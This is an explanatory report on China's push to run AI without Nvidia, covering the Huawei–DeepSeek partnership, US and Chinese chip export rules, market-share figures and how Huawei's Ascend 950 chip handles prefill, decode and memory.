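# Huawei, DeepSeek and China's effort to run AI without Nvidia

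## What an AI stack is and what Huawei and DeepSeek each supply

AI developers in most countries rely on chips and software from one American company, Nvidia. Chinese companies are trying to replace that whole system with a domestic one. Two firms, Huawei and DeepSeek, do much of the work. Huawei, a maker of telecoms equipment and phones in Shenzhen, designs the Ascend AI chips and assembles them into very large machines, the newest of which is the Atlas 950. DeepSeek, an AI lab in Hangzhou, develops language models and publishes software that makes such models run well on Huawei's chips.

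The effort became more urgent in November 2026, when the US Commerce Department began to require licences from overseas data centres that host advanced chips for Chinese users. Many Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips that way. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, by the technology commentator Parekh (2026), cites a report in The Information later that month that Chinese AI firms faced a "dire future", and a New York Times headline of 26 November that called Huawei central to China's AI push. A day later, the state-run Global Times published a more optimistic report, *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), which said that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had supported a new SenseTime model on the day of its release. According to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story in AsiaOne, China's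 three largest internet companies are redirecting part of their 2027 spending on Nvidia to domestic suppliers. Tencent is considering moving as much as half, though none of the three has settled on an amount.

Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia inside China by then. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press, in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), that the company held about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. The brokerage Bernstein's forecast for 2026 gives Huawei more than 50% and Nvidia about 8%. That forecast covers only the market inside China, so it would not include chips that Chinese companies order abroad. The Chinese commentator AI钦天监 (2026), in *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货*, cites the forecast and points out that these orders were also growing. Tencent alone had leased about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia from the American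 firm Oracle.

### One request, step by step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with a fixed procedure for combining them with text. It takes in and produces text as tokens, units that are often parts of words. Developers set the parameters by training, in which the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text and a program adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions to make the errors smaller. Pretraining is the first and largest part of training, and post-training then refines the model into a useful assistant. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip designed for that arithmetic is called an accelerator. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs, and Huawei calls its own NPUs.

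DeepSeek has published figures for its own service on Huawei's machines. *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (崔, 2026), an article in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, gives the average input as 98,400 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Inputs get this long because a program working through a long task sends the task's whole history with every new request.

The first phase is prefill, in which the accelerators read the whole input at once. For each token they compute two sets of numbers: a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which carries its content forward. Every later token needs these results, so the system stores them in the KV cache. If the next request begins with the same text, the system can fetch the stored results and skip the computation. DeepSeek's service did this for 97.2% of the input. That leaves about 2,750 tokens of new text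 to process in an average request; without the cache, the accelerators would have to process about 36 times as many. The median wait for the first token of the answer was 277 milliseconds.

In the next phase, decode, the model produces one token at a time and must add each to the text before it can start the next. DeepSeek reports 137.9 tokens per second for a single stream of output, or about 7 milliseconds per token. At that rate, a 500-token answer takes between three and four seconds.

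The two phases strain different parts of the chip. In prefill, the accelerator processes thousands of tokens together and uses each parameter many times per read from memory, so speed depends mainly on arithmetic. In decode, it must read the parameters again for each new token. A service can share each read among many users by batching their requests, but the chip must still fetch a separate KV cache for each user. Decode speed therefore tends to be limited by how fast the chip can read memory. This is why accelerator makers pay for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor.

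A chip's speed also depends on how many bits each number takes up. The FP8 format uses eight bits per number, and FP4 uses four. Shorter numbers take less room and allow more operations per second, but they are rounded more coarsely. *From chips to systems* (Zhou and She, 2026) describes an Atlas 950 with 1,024 accelerators on show in Shanghai, for which Huawei claimed 1 EFLOPS in FP8 and 2 EFLOPS in FP4. (An EFLOPS is a million trillion operations per second.) Both figures are for the same hardware, so a quoted speed is ambiguous without its format. The format also affects how many parameters fit in memory. The Ascend 950PR that the research firm SemiAnalysis tested has 128 GiB of HBM, enough for about 137 billion parameters in FP8 or twice that in FP4, if nothing else needed the space.

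The largest models are too big for a single chip. Many of them, including DeepSeek's, use a design called mixture of experts, in which parts of the model are divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. If a layer has 256 experts and selects eight for each token, the experts do a thirty-second of the arithmetic they would do if the token went through them all. All 256 must still be held in memory, because the next token may need a different eight. Developers therefore spread the experts over many chips, and each token's data has to cross the network to its experts and back in every such layer. Slow links leave expensive chips idle while they wait for data.

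That traffic is one reason to build a supernode, a group of accelerators with links so fast that software can treat the group as one machine. The full version of the Atlas 950 joins 8,192 accelerators, according to *China's Race for Nvidia Alternatives in AI Chips*.

### The layers and who fills them

An AI stack is the whole set of parts needed to build and run a model. Engineers call it a stack because each layer depends on the one beneath it.

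| Layer | Nvidia's side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Nvidia's GPUs | Huawei's Ascend NPUs; also chips from Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and others |
| Network between accelerators | Nvidia's NVLink | Huawei's UnifiedBus |
| Programming platform | Nvidia's CUDA | Huawei's CANN |
| Tools and libraries for kernels | Nvidia's libraries, plus those of model developers, DeepSeek among them | Huawei's libraries, plus TileLang and DeepSeek's libraries for Ascend |
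| Software for training and serving | PyTorch, vLLM and other open-source programs | Huawei's MindSpore, DeepSeek's DeepInfer, and the same open-source programs with adapters |

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. Programmers write kernels with a platform's tools, CUDA for Nvidia's chips and CANN for Huawei's, and a kernel written for one platform does not run on the other. TileLang is an open-source language meant to ease that problem, since a compiler can translate it for different makers' chips. Higher in the stack, most developers describe their models in PyTorch, a framework originally developed at Meta. Tom's Hardware notes that Huawei's software includes a translation layer for PyTorch models.

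Nvidia's hold on developers depends on these rows as much as on its chips. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an industry analyst tells Chu (2026) that engineers tuned most inference software around CUDA for years, and that Huawei then had to spend a long time adapting it to its own hardware. *The Co-Design*, from the newsletter China AI Dispatch, reports that only CUDA fully supported DeepSeek's V3 model at launch, while both CUDA and CANN fully supported V4 when it came out in April 2026. However, Chen points out that even when a model runs on the first day, each chip still needs its own tuning of operations, memory and parallel computing.

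The two columns also overlap. According to Chu, DeepInfer, the program DeepSeek uses to serve its models, runs on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, and much of the open-source software near the top of the stack is shared. A Chinese stack in this sense is one that no longer needs Nvidia's products, even if some of its code was written by non-Chinese developers.

### What each company gets from the other

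Huawei came to AI chips as a large industrial company with a supply problem. In 2020, US sanctions barred TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the most advanced chips, from producing for it (Caixin Global, 2025). Huawei has responded by competing with whole systems. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, called supernodes "our answer to surging demand for computing", and the company ties this approach to the manufacturing processes practically available in mainland China, according to TelecomTV's *As China sidelines Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba step up*. If each chip is weaker, more of them must work together. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model (The Irish Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips*, 2026).

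DeepSeek is much smaller than Huawei. It became famous worldwide in January 2025 for a strong model that it had trained at unusually low cost. It lets anyone download the parameters of its main models and has published a good deal of the low-level software behind them, at first for Nvidia's chips.

*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study, describes what each company gives the other. Huawei has its own language models, called Pangu, but no frontier laboratory whose work would prove that Ascend chips can train and run the best models. DeepSeek has such models but cannot buy the computing power it needs. So Huawei supplies the hardware and the software closest to it, while DeepSeek supplies demanding workloads and engineers who know how to make them fast. Shan and Patel see DeepSeek's release of Ascend versions of its programming tools and libraries on 30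 September 2026 as a product of this exchange. AI钦天监 observes that these versions correspond one for one to those DeepSeek had published for Nvidia.

Other evidence fits their account. DeepSeek said in September that Huawei had fully supported the work and that the two companies had jointly developed a supernode solution with 128 Ascend 950 chips, according to Reuters in *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). China AI Dispatch reports that DeepSeek has also told customers that deeper price cuts for its V4-Pro model depend on the arrival of Ascend 950 supernodes, as one would expect from a company short of computing power. Two people familiar with the matter told The Information, in *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*, that DeepSeek is also helping to shape the design of future Huawei chips.

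The size of the trade is less certain. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) repeats a Taiwanese report that DeepSeek is ordering 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, worth about $2.56 billion, for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The report is second-hand, and the chips may not all be delivered. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to be using mainly Huawei's stack in 2028 or perhaps 2027, so even by their estimate the move was far from complete in October 2026. The relationship is also not exclusive, since Huawei sells to Tencent and ByteDance, and DeepSeek still maintains its software for Nvidia.

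### Four meanings of "without Nvidia"

People use the phrase for four achievements that differ greatly in difficulty. The easiest is to serve a finished model on domestic chips. The model's parameters no longer change, so engineers can tune their software to one model on one kind of hardware and add machines as customers arrive. DeepSeek already serves large numbers of users this way, running its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips, according to 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026).

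Post-training is more demanding on hardware. In a common form, the model writes many answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the developers' software adjusts the model's parameters to favour the better ones. Much of that work is inference, but the rest is training, which places heavier demands on memory and the network. Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post in June that a DeepSeek model had been refined on Huawei chips, and added that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training.

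Pretraining a leading model is even harder. Thousands of accelerators must work in sync for weeks, constantly exchanging corrections to the parameters, and one faulty chip or link can halt the run. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, lists five models trained on Chinese chips and describes a growing number of laboratories experimenting with the earlier phases of training.

Announcements often blur these first three meanings. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4, it said that it had optimized the model for Ascend. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* rightly treats which chips trained the model as a separate question, since a model can run very well on a chip that wasn't used to train it. Chen's article makes a similar mistake. As evidence that domestic chips are gaining ground in training, it cites a trial in which Zhipu ran its GLM-5.3-Flash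 model on 100,000 Chinese chips and processed 62 trillion tokens, but by that description the chips were serving the model.

The last meaning is that China can make the chips themselves with no foreign inputs. Even an accelerator designed in Shenzhen needs HBM, and the factory that makes it needs lithography machines to print the circuits. *Huawei Connect 2025*, by the consultancy Forrester, notes that export controls prevent Huawei from getting the most advanced of these machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes. A Chinese company could pretrain, refine and serve all its models on Ascend chips and still depend on imports, if those chips are made with foreign equipment or use foreign memory. Factory output also limits how many customers can switch, and the people who described the new budgets to Reuters said that domestic production cannot keep pace with demand.

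## How American and Chinese rules moved buyers away from Nvidia

The American and Chinese governments have both pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips. Since 2022 the United States has limited which Nvidia chips can be exported to China, and it has changed the limits several times. Since the summer of 2025 Chinese officials have also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that the US government was willing to allow.

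### The first limits, and the chips Nvidia built to fit them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, issued the first broad rule in October 2022. According to a later BIS notice, which FR Tracker reproduces, one part of the rule restricted advanced chips, supercomputer projects and dealings with certain companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, and the other restricted chipmaking equipment. In the notice, BIS cites Chinese work on AI for mass surveillance and intelligent weapons as a reason for the controls.

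Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number, was at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions, but the company could avoid the rule by lowering either figure. It made two chips for China, the A800 and the H800, with links of 400 gigabytes per second and almost the same arithmetic speed for AI as the originals.

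BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by replacing the link-speed test with a limit on total processing performance, or TPP, which is again operations per second times bits. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion FP8 operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, more than three times the new limit of 4,800. A second, lower limit applied to chips with high performance for their area, so that a seller could not supply many small chips in place of a large one. The new rules restricted both the A800 and the H800.

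Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of just under 2,400, about 15% of the H100's. But BIS had not limited memory speed for chips of this class, and the H20 read its HBM faster than the H100 did. The H20 was therefore poor for training but rather good for decode, which depends mainly on memory speed.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the company said the government had promised to grant licences, and in August the Trump administration agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. Companies plan data centres several years ahead, and two policy changes in about four months gave them good reason to doubt any Nvidia delivery date.

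### The H200 rule of January 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its TPP is more than six times that of the H20.

The formal terms appeared in the Federal Register (2026) and took effect on 15 January. BIS had previously reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial, but would now review them case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above both limits.

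An exporter must meet many conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. The Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and do so in the United States, although the chips are made in Taiwan.

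BIS also capped total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. American customers were already moving from the H200 to Blackwell, so this cap was unlikely to rise much. BIS expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year.

The easing applied to exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. A Chinese firm could apply for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but BIS would normally refuse them to the firm's subsidiary in Malaysia.

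### The overseas route

That subsidiary could still rent time on such chips from a foreign operator, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. These arrangements had grown large, with Tencent leasing about 100,000 chips from Oracle.

On 15 November 2026, BIS announced a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Unusually, BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

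The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. BIS goes by where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts as Chinese.

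"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s or H200s at roughly 15,800 TPP each. Tencent's reported lease would be more than 130 times the threshold even if all the chips were of that older generation. An operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share resources over a network. The licence requirement also covers later changes of use, such as when an operator switches its chips from American customers to a Chinese customer.

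The rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published, according to Morrison Foerster. Some news reports, including Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), wrongly said it would take effect after 90 days. The 90 days are for data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold, which have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Much of the rented computing power was therefore probably still running in early December, and Chinese customers were reacting to a loss they expected in the new year.

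BIS added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it considers diversion to China likely. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The requirement makes it harder for Chinese customers to find another data centre that will rent them chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) also predicts much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

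The rule contains an exception for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show a user. These systems account for a large part of the computing done by companies such as ByteDance. BIS may still change the rule. It is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster identify the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites as points the industry could contest. In the same document, BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

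### Beijing's guidance against Nvidia

The Chinese measures are harder to document because officials issued most of them as private guidance. In one of the few public steps, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20. Nvidia had announced the chip's return about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its products had any back doors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of one.

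In August 2025, according to Bloomberg, Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. In November, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only domestic chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

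Orders for the H20 barely recovered. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that large orders never came. She blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Nvidia had its American licences by then, so US controls alone cannot explain the weak sales.

The H200 ran into the same difficulty. In January 2026, as the American rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been told not to let the chip in, and that officials had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies. But when Nvidia published its results in late February, it had still earned nothing from the H200 in China. The US government had approved small amounts, and Nvidia did not know whether China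 would let them in.

Each sale therefore needed permission from both governments. The American terms kept volumes small and required a lot of paperwork, but Chinese permission seems to have been the bigger obstacle, since even the chips with US licences had brought in no revenue. China's AI companies badly wanted the H200, which was better than anything they could buy at home, but every large order would have taken business from the domestic chipmakers that Beijing wanted to build up. Letting selected buyers import a limited number would be a compromise between these interests.

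Huawei's Eric Xu made the case for domestic chips to reporters at the company's annual conference on 17 September 2026. According to a Chinese transcript of the session, he conceded that Chinese chips may be less advanced but argued that their supply is at least assured, so customers need not worry about it from day to day. Xu has a commercial interest in this argument, but the history of the H20 makes it reasonable. His answer to a question about foreign markets weakens it somewhat, because he said Huawei could not yet meet demand within China. Customers who choose Huawei to avoid the risk of new rules from Washington may therefore have to wait for chips.

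### What the market figures count

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, said the company's share was about 95% before the controls, to show how much it had lost. That figure is Nvidia's own. The most detailed recent count is from the research firm IDC. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, reports that IDC counted accelerators shipped for data centres in China between January and June 2026. The table gives IDC's market shares. The unit counts for Nvidia and Huawei are also IDC's; the others are calculated from the shares and a total of about two million chips.

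| Supplier | Share of shipments, January to June 2026 | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |
| All others | 19% | about 380,000 |

Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, or by roughly 530,000 chips. Huawei's shipments rose from a little over 300,000, an increase equal to about half of Nvidia's decline. Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

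Domestic chips seem very likely to have passed 50% of the market. The five Chinese suppliers named in the table have 47% between them, and the six others that IDC tracks would need only a little over 3% to bring the domestic total above half. The table can't confirm this because its last row combines those six with any foreign makers other than Nvidia. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports another IDC figure, 1.016 million accelerators that are not GPUs, which is just over half of the market. Most of those chips are Chinese, but the figure leaves out Chinese GPUs.

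Bernstein's forecast of about 8% for Nvidia for all of 2026 is hard to reconcile with this count. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in the first half. If that were 8% of the year's total, Chinese customers would receive about 8.5 million accelerators in 2026, but they had received only two million by the end of June. Either Bernstein was measuring something else, such as the value of sales, or it expected Nvidia's business to shrink much faster than it did. The two sets of percentages therefore can't be compared to show a trend.

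Xu's claim that Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia is also hard to check. In the transcript, Xu says data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect, but Ascend is ahead on the data Huawei has. In Jiemian News's more cautious account of the same session, Ascend "should" have passed Nvidia. Xu gave no number and no period. By IDC's count, Nvidia was still ahead by 106,000 chips in the first half of the year. With Huawei growing and Nvidia shrinking at those rates, Huawei could well have passed Nvidia by September, so the claim may be right for the months just before Xu made it.

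Nvidia's own forecasts are hard to reconcile with IDC's count of 678,000 chips in six months. Chen reports that in its results of 17 November, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter and assumed that none of it would come from data-centre computing in China. Nvidia had made the same assumption in its February forecast, so the new rule on overseas data centres probably doesn't explain it. IDC's count may include weaker chips that need no licence, or stock that distributors and server makers had bought earlier, but TechNode gives no breakdown by model. Until someone publishes one, IDC's figure for Nvidia calls for more caution than any other in the table.

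These figures are shares of chips or sales. An H200 is far more powerful than many of the chips in the lower rows of the table, so China relies on Nvidia for computing power more than the 34% share suggests, even before counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Next year's budgets and the smaller chipmakers

On 2 December, Reuters reported on 2027 chip budgets at Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, citing four people familiar with the plans. Several other accounts are based on this story, which AsiaOne carries in full. The money had been meant for Nvidia chips and computing services, which would include the kind of rented capacity that the November rule restricts. The story is therefore good evidence of a reaction to the rule, but the companies were still revising their plans and could change them again if operators abroad obtain licences.

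Demand is rising so fast that Nvidia's share could shrink without reducing the total amount of computing. Chen puts average daily use in China at about 500 trillion tokens in June 2026, nearly four times the level of December 2025. Huawei cannot fill its existing orders, so some of this demand will go to smaller suppliers.

T-Head, Alibaba's chip design company, is the largest of them by IDC's count. Its obvious first customer is Alibaba's cloud business, which can adapt its software to T-Head's chips and offer the result to others as a service. The Global Times reported that Alibaba Cloud put a supernode based on T-Head's Zhenwu M890 chip into service in Inner Mongolia in August 2026, for models with two trillion parameters. Kunlunxin began in a similar way inside the search company Baidu.

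Cambricon, a Beijing company founded in 2016, has no such parent. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two companies were expected to gain a much larger share of the Chinese market for AI servers. At that point, Cambricon still shipped fewer than one chip for every five of Huawei's. Hygon, whose background is in ordinary server processors developed from a design licensed from AMD, also sells accelerators.

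Moore Threads, Biren, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX are younger or smaller, and IDC doesn't list any of them separately in its published market shares. All four design GPUs, so their approach is closer to Nvidia's than Huawei's is. Moore Threads' founder, Zhang Jianzhong, used to run Nvidia's business in China, and several of MetaX's founders came from AMD. The US government put Moore Threads and Biren on the Entity List in October 2023, which cut them off from TSMC's factories. All four companies raised money on the Shanghai or Hong Kong stock exchange in December 2025 and January 2026, when the dispute over the H200 was at its height and investors could expect Chinese customers to need other suppliers.

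Having this many suppliers makes a buyer less exposed to shortages at any one of them, but the buyer has to adapt its software to each supplier's chips. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute that Chen cites, regards poor compatibility between chips as a major obstacle to using the country's computing power flexibly.

### Launch-day support for SenseNova Loop-9B

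Chinese chipmakers have tried to reduce that problem by preparing their software for a new model before its developer releases it. The industry calls this "Day 0" adaptation. More than ten chipmakers did this for SenseNova Loop-9B, which SenseTime, an AI company best known for image recognition, released on 17 November 2026. Chen names Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren.

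The chipmakers announced the adaptations themselves. 每日经济新闻's *寒武纪完成商汤SenseNova Loop-9B适配* (2026) is a one-sentence notice that Cambricon had adapted the model to its chips. 第一财经's *沐曦股份完成日日新SenseNova Loop-9B模型Day 0适配* (2026) reports MetaX's statement that it was among the first domestic platforms to do so. Neither notice gives a speed or a cost, so they show only that the model runs on these chips.

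SenseNova Loop-9B is also easy to run. It has about nine billion parameters, according to SenseTime's release text, published as 中华网's *SenseNova Loop-9B 正式版* (2026). Text passes through the middle 24 of its 32 layers twice, so the model does the computation of 56 layers while the chip stores only 32. With its parameters cut to four bits each, the model takes up about 4.9 gigabytes, and SenseTime says it can run in less than 10 gigabytes of memory. The company presents this as a way to get good results from chips with little memory, and reports that the model roughly matches Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model three times its size, on a test of data analysis.

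Ten chipmakers supported Loop-9B on its first day, which is a sign of good coordination. But the model fits easily on one accelerator, so the chipmakers did not have to spread it over a network of chips, and their support is weak evidence that they could serve a model like DeepSeek's.

Nvidia's platform was also still the starting point for outside developers. SenseTime's verified set-up for the preview version used CUDA 13.0, and the sample code in the release text is written for a CUDA device. Developers could follow those instructions unchanged on an Nvidia chip, but needed the chipmaker's adapted version to use a Chinese one.

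Even so, early support can let customers try a domestic chip sooner, and the smaller chipmakers need those customers. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst Chen interviewed, expects sales of inference chips to give Chinese companies the money and experience they need to develop better training chips.

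## How the Ascend 950 chip works

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions. They use the same processor silicon and differ mainly in their memory. The 950PR is for prefill and recommender systems, and the 950DT is for decode and training. Huawei first described both in Xu's *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), a keynote at the company's conference that year. It has since published an architecture white paper with more exact figures. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* summarizes the white paper and other documents on the Ascend line.

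### One multiplication, from memory to result

Suppose one layer of a model contains a table of parameters with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, about 67 million numbers. In FP8 each number takes one byte, so the table fills 67 megabytes of HBM. The data for each token is a list of 8,192 numbers, which the chip multiplies by the table to get a new list for the next step.

The full design has 36 identical units to share this work. Each unit has one cube core, which multiplies matrices, and two vector cores, which do nearly everything else. The kernel cuts the table into tiles and assigns them to the cube cores. Programmers can fix the assignment in advance if they know the sizes, but in a live service they often don't, because every user's text has a different length. The chip therefore has a few small general-purpose processors of its own, called AI CPUs, to work out the assignment as requests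 come in. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), an earlier SemiAnalysis study, examined a recording of DeepSeek's V4 Flash model running on 950DT chips. The AI CPUs planned the work once for each pass through the model, while the other cores were busy, so the planning added almost no time. Without them, the chip would have had to hand the planning to the server's main processor and wait for the result.

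A tile leaves HBM, passes through a cache that all the cores share, and enters the small L1 buffer inside the unit. The core then copies pieces of the tile into two smaller buffers beside the multipliers. According to Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 300x*, which describes another Ascend chip, one of these buffers, L0A, holds the left-hand matrix, and the other, L0B, holds the right-hand one.

The cube core multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once. In the original Ascend 910 of 2019, TechInsights counted 4,096 multipliers per core, each able to multiply two FP16 (16-bit) numbers and add the product to a running total every clock cycle. Multiplying two 16-by-16 tables takes exactly 4,096 multiplications. The totals build up in a third buffer, L0C, until the core has processed all of a row's 8,192 numbers.

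The vector cores might next apply a simple function to every number, rescale the list and round it back to FP8. Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 220x* explains that in the previous generation, cube and vector cores had to pass each intermediate result through the chip's main memory. Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x* describes a newer design that has the same ratio of cores as the 950 and is probably the one the 950 uses. It adds a direct path from L0C to the vector cores' buffer, and another from that buffer to L1. Attention, the step in which a model weighs the relevance of earlier tokens, gains a lot from these paths because it consists of a multiplication, some vector work and then another multiplication.

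Huawei also changed how the vector cores read memory. The older chips fetched at least 512 bytes at a time, while the 950 can fetch 128. If a program needs 128 bytes from each of many scattered places, the older chips discard three quarters of what they read. DeepSeek's V4 reads memory this way because it selects only some of the stored tokens to attend to. The vector cores can now run many small threads that each use their own memory addresses, which is closer to how programmers write code for Nvidia's GPUs.

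When several chips split a multiplication, they have to add up their partial results. A separate communication engine on the 950 reads a partial result from another chip, adds it to the local one and stores the sum. Meanwhile, the cube and vector cores can work on the next tile.

### Two dies, one memory

A die is a single piece of silicon, and the 950 has four of them besides its memory. Two compute dies carry the cube and vector cores, with 18 units on each, and the other two dies handle connections to the outside. The compute dies share 128 megabytes of cache. The hardware keeps this cache consistent, so when a core on one die changes a number, cores on the other die see the new value. Programmers can therefore write a kernel as if for one large die.

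Huawei made the 950's compute dies much smaller than the 910C's. The research group Epoch AI puts each one at about 400 square millimetres, against about 665 for each of the two in the 910C, and thinks Huawei wanted fewer defective dies from its Chinese manufacturer. The smaller area reduces the chip's computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists the 910C at up to 800 trillion FP16 operations per second. The best 950DT performs 547 trillion, about a third fewer, with about 40% less silicon.

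The 950 computes faster than the 910C only with shorter numbers. Its cube cores run twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16 and four times as fast in MXFP4, a kind of FP4 in which small groups of numbers share a scale factor. The 910C supports neither FP8 nor MXFP4. Huawei has also added its own 8-bit format, HiF8, which it says is nearly as precise as FP16. An FP16 model moved from the 910C to the 950 without conversion could run more slowly, so much of the chip's value depends on models that work well in eight or four bits.

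### Why there are two versions

The same 67-megabyte table shows why one chip design needs two kinds of memory. Multiplying the table by one token's list takes about 134 million operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Each extra token adds to the arithmetic time, but the chip needs to read the table only once per batch. The examples here use inputs of one token, as in decode for a single user, and 2,750 tokens, the average amount of new text per request in DeepSeek's service.

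| Step | 950PR (32 cube cores) | 950DT (36 cube cores) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the table from memory | 42 microseconds | 17 microseconds |
| Arithmetic for 1 token | 0.15 microseconds | 0.13 microseconds |
| Arithmetic for 2,750 tokens | 402 microseconds | 357 microseconds |

The chip can read one tile while it multiplies another, so the slower activity determines the total time. For one token, reading takes nearly 300 times as long as multiplying on the 950PR, and the 950DT finishes about 2.5 times sooner because its memory is 2.5 times as fast. For 2,750 tokens, multiplying takes longer than reading, so the 950DT's expensive memory hardly helps. The 950DT is still about 12% faster, but only because it has four more cube cores.

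When a service batches requests from many users, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equal time at about 290 tokens per batch on the 950PR and about 130 on the 950DT. Mixture-of-experts models need far larger batches to reach that balance. If each token goes to eight of 256 experts, an average expert receives one token in 32, so the 950PR would need more than 9,000 tokens in a batch to use its multipliers fully. Memory bandwidth is likely to keep limiting decode even in a busy service, because the chip must also read the KV caches.

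The 950PR uses a memory Huawei calls HiBL 1.0 and describes as a low-cost form of HBM, so customers who need a chip for prefill can avoid paying for bandwidth they would not use. Xu gave this saving as Huawei's reason for making two versions of the chip. The 950DT has a faster memory, HiZQ 2.0, and is meant for decode and training, which both need fast memory and fast links.

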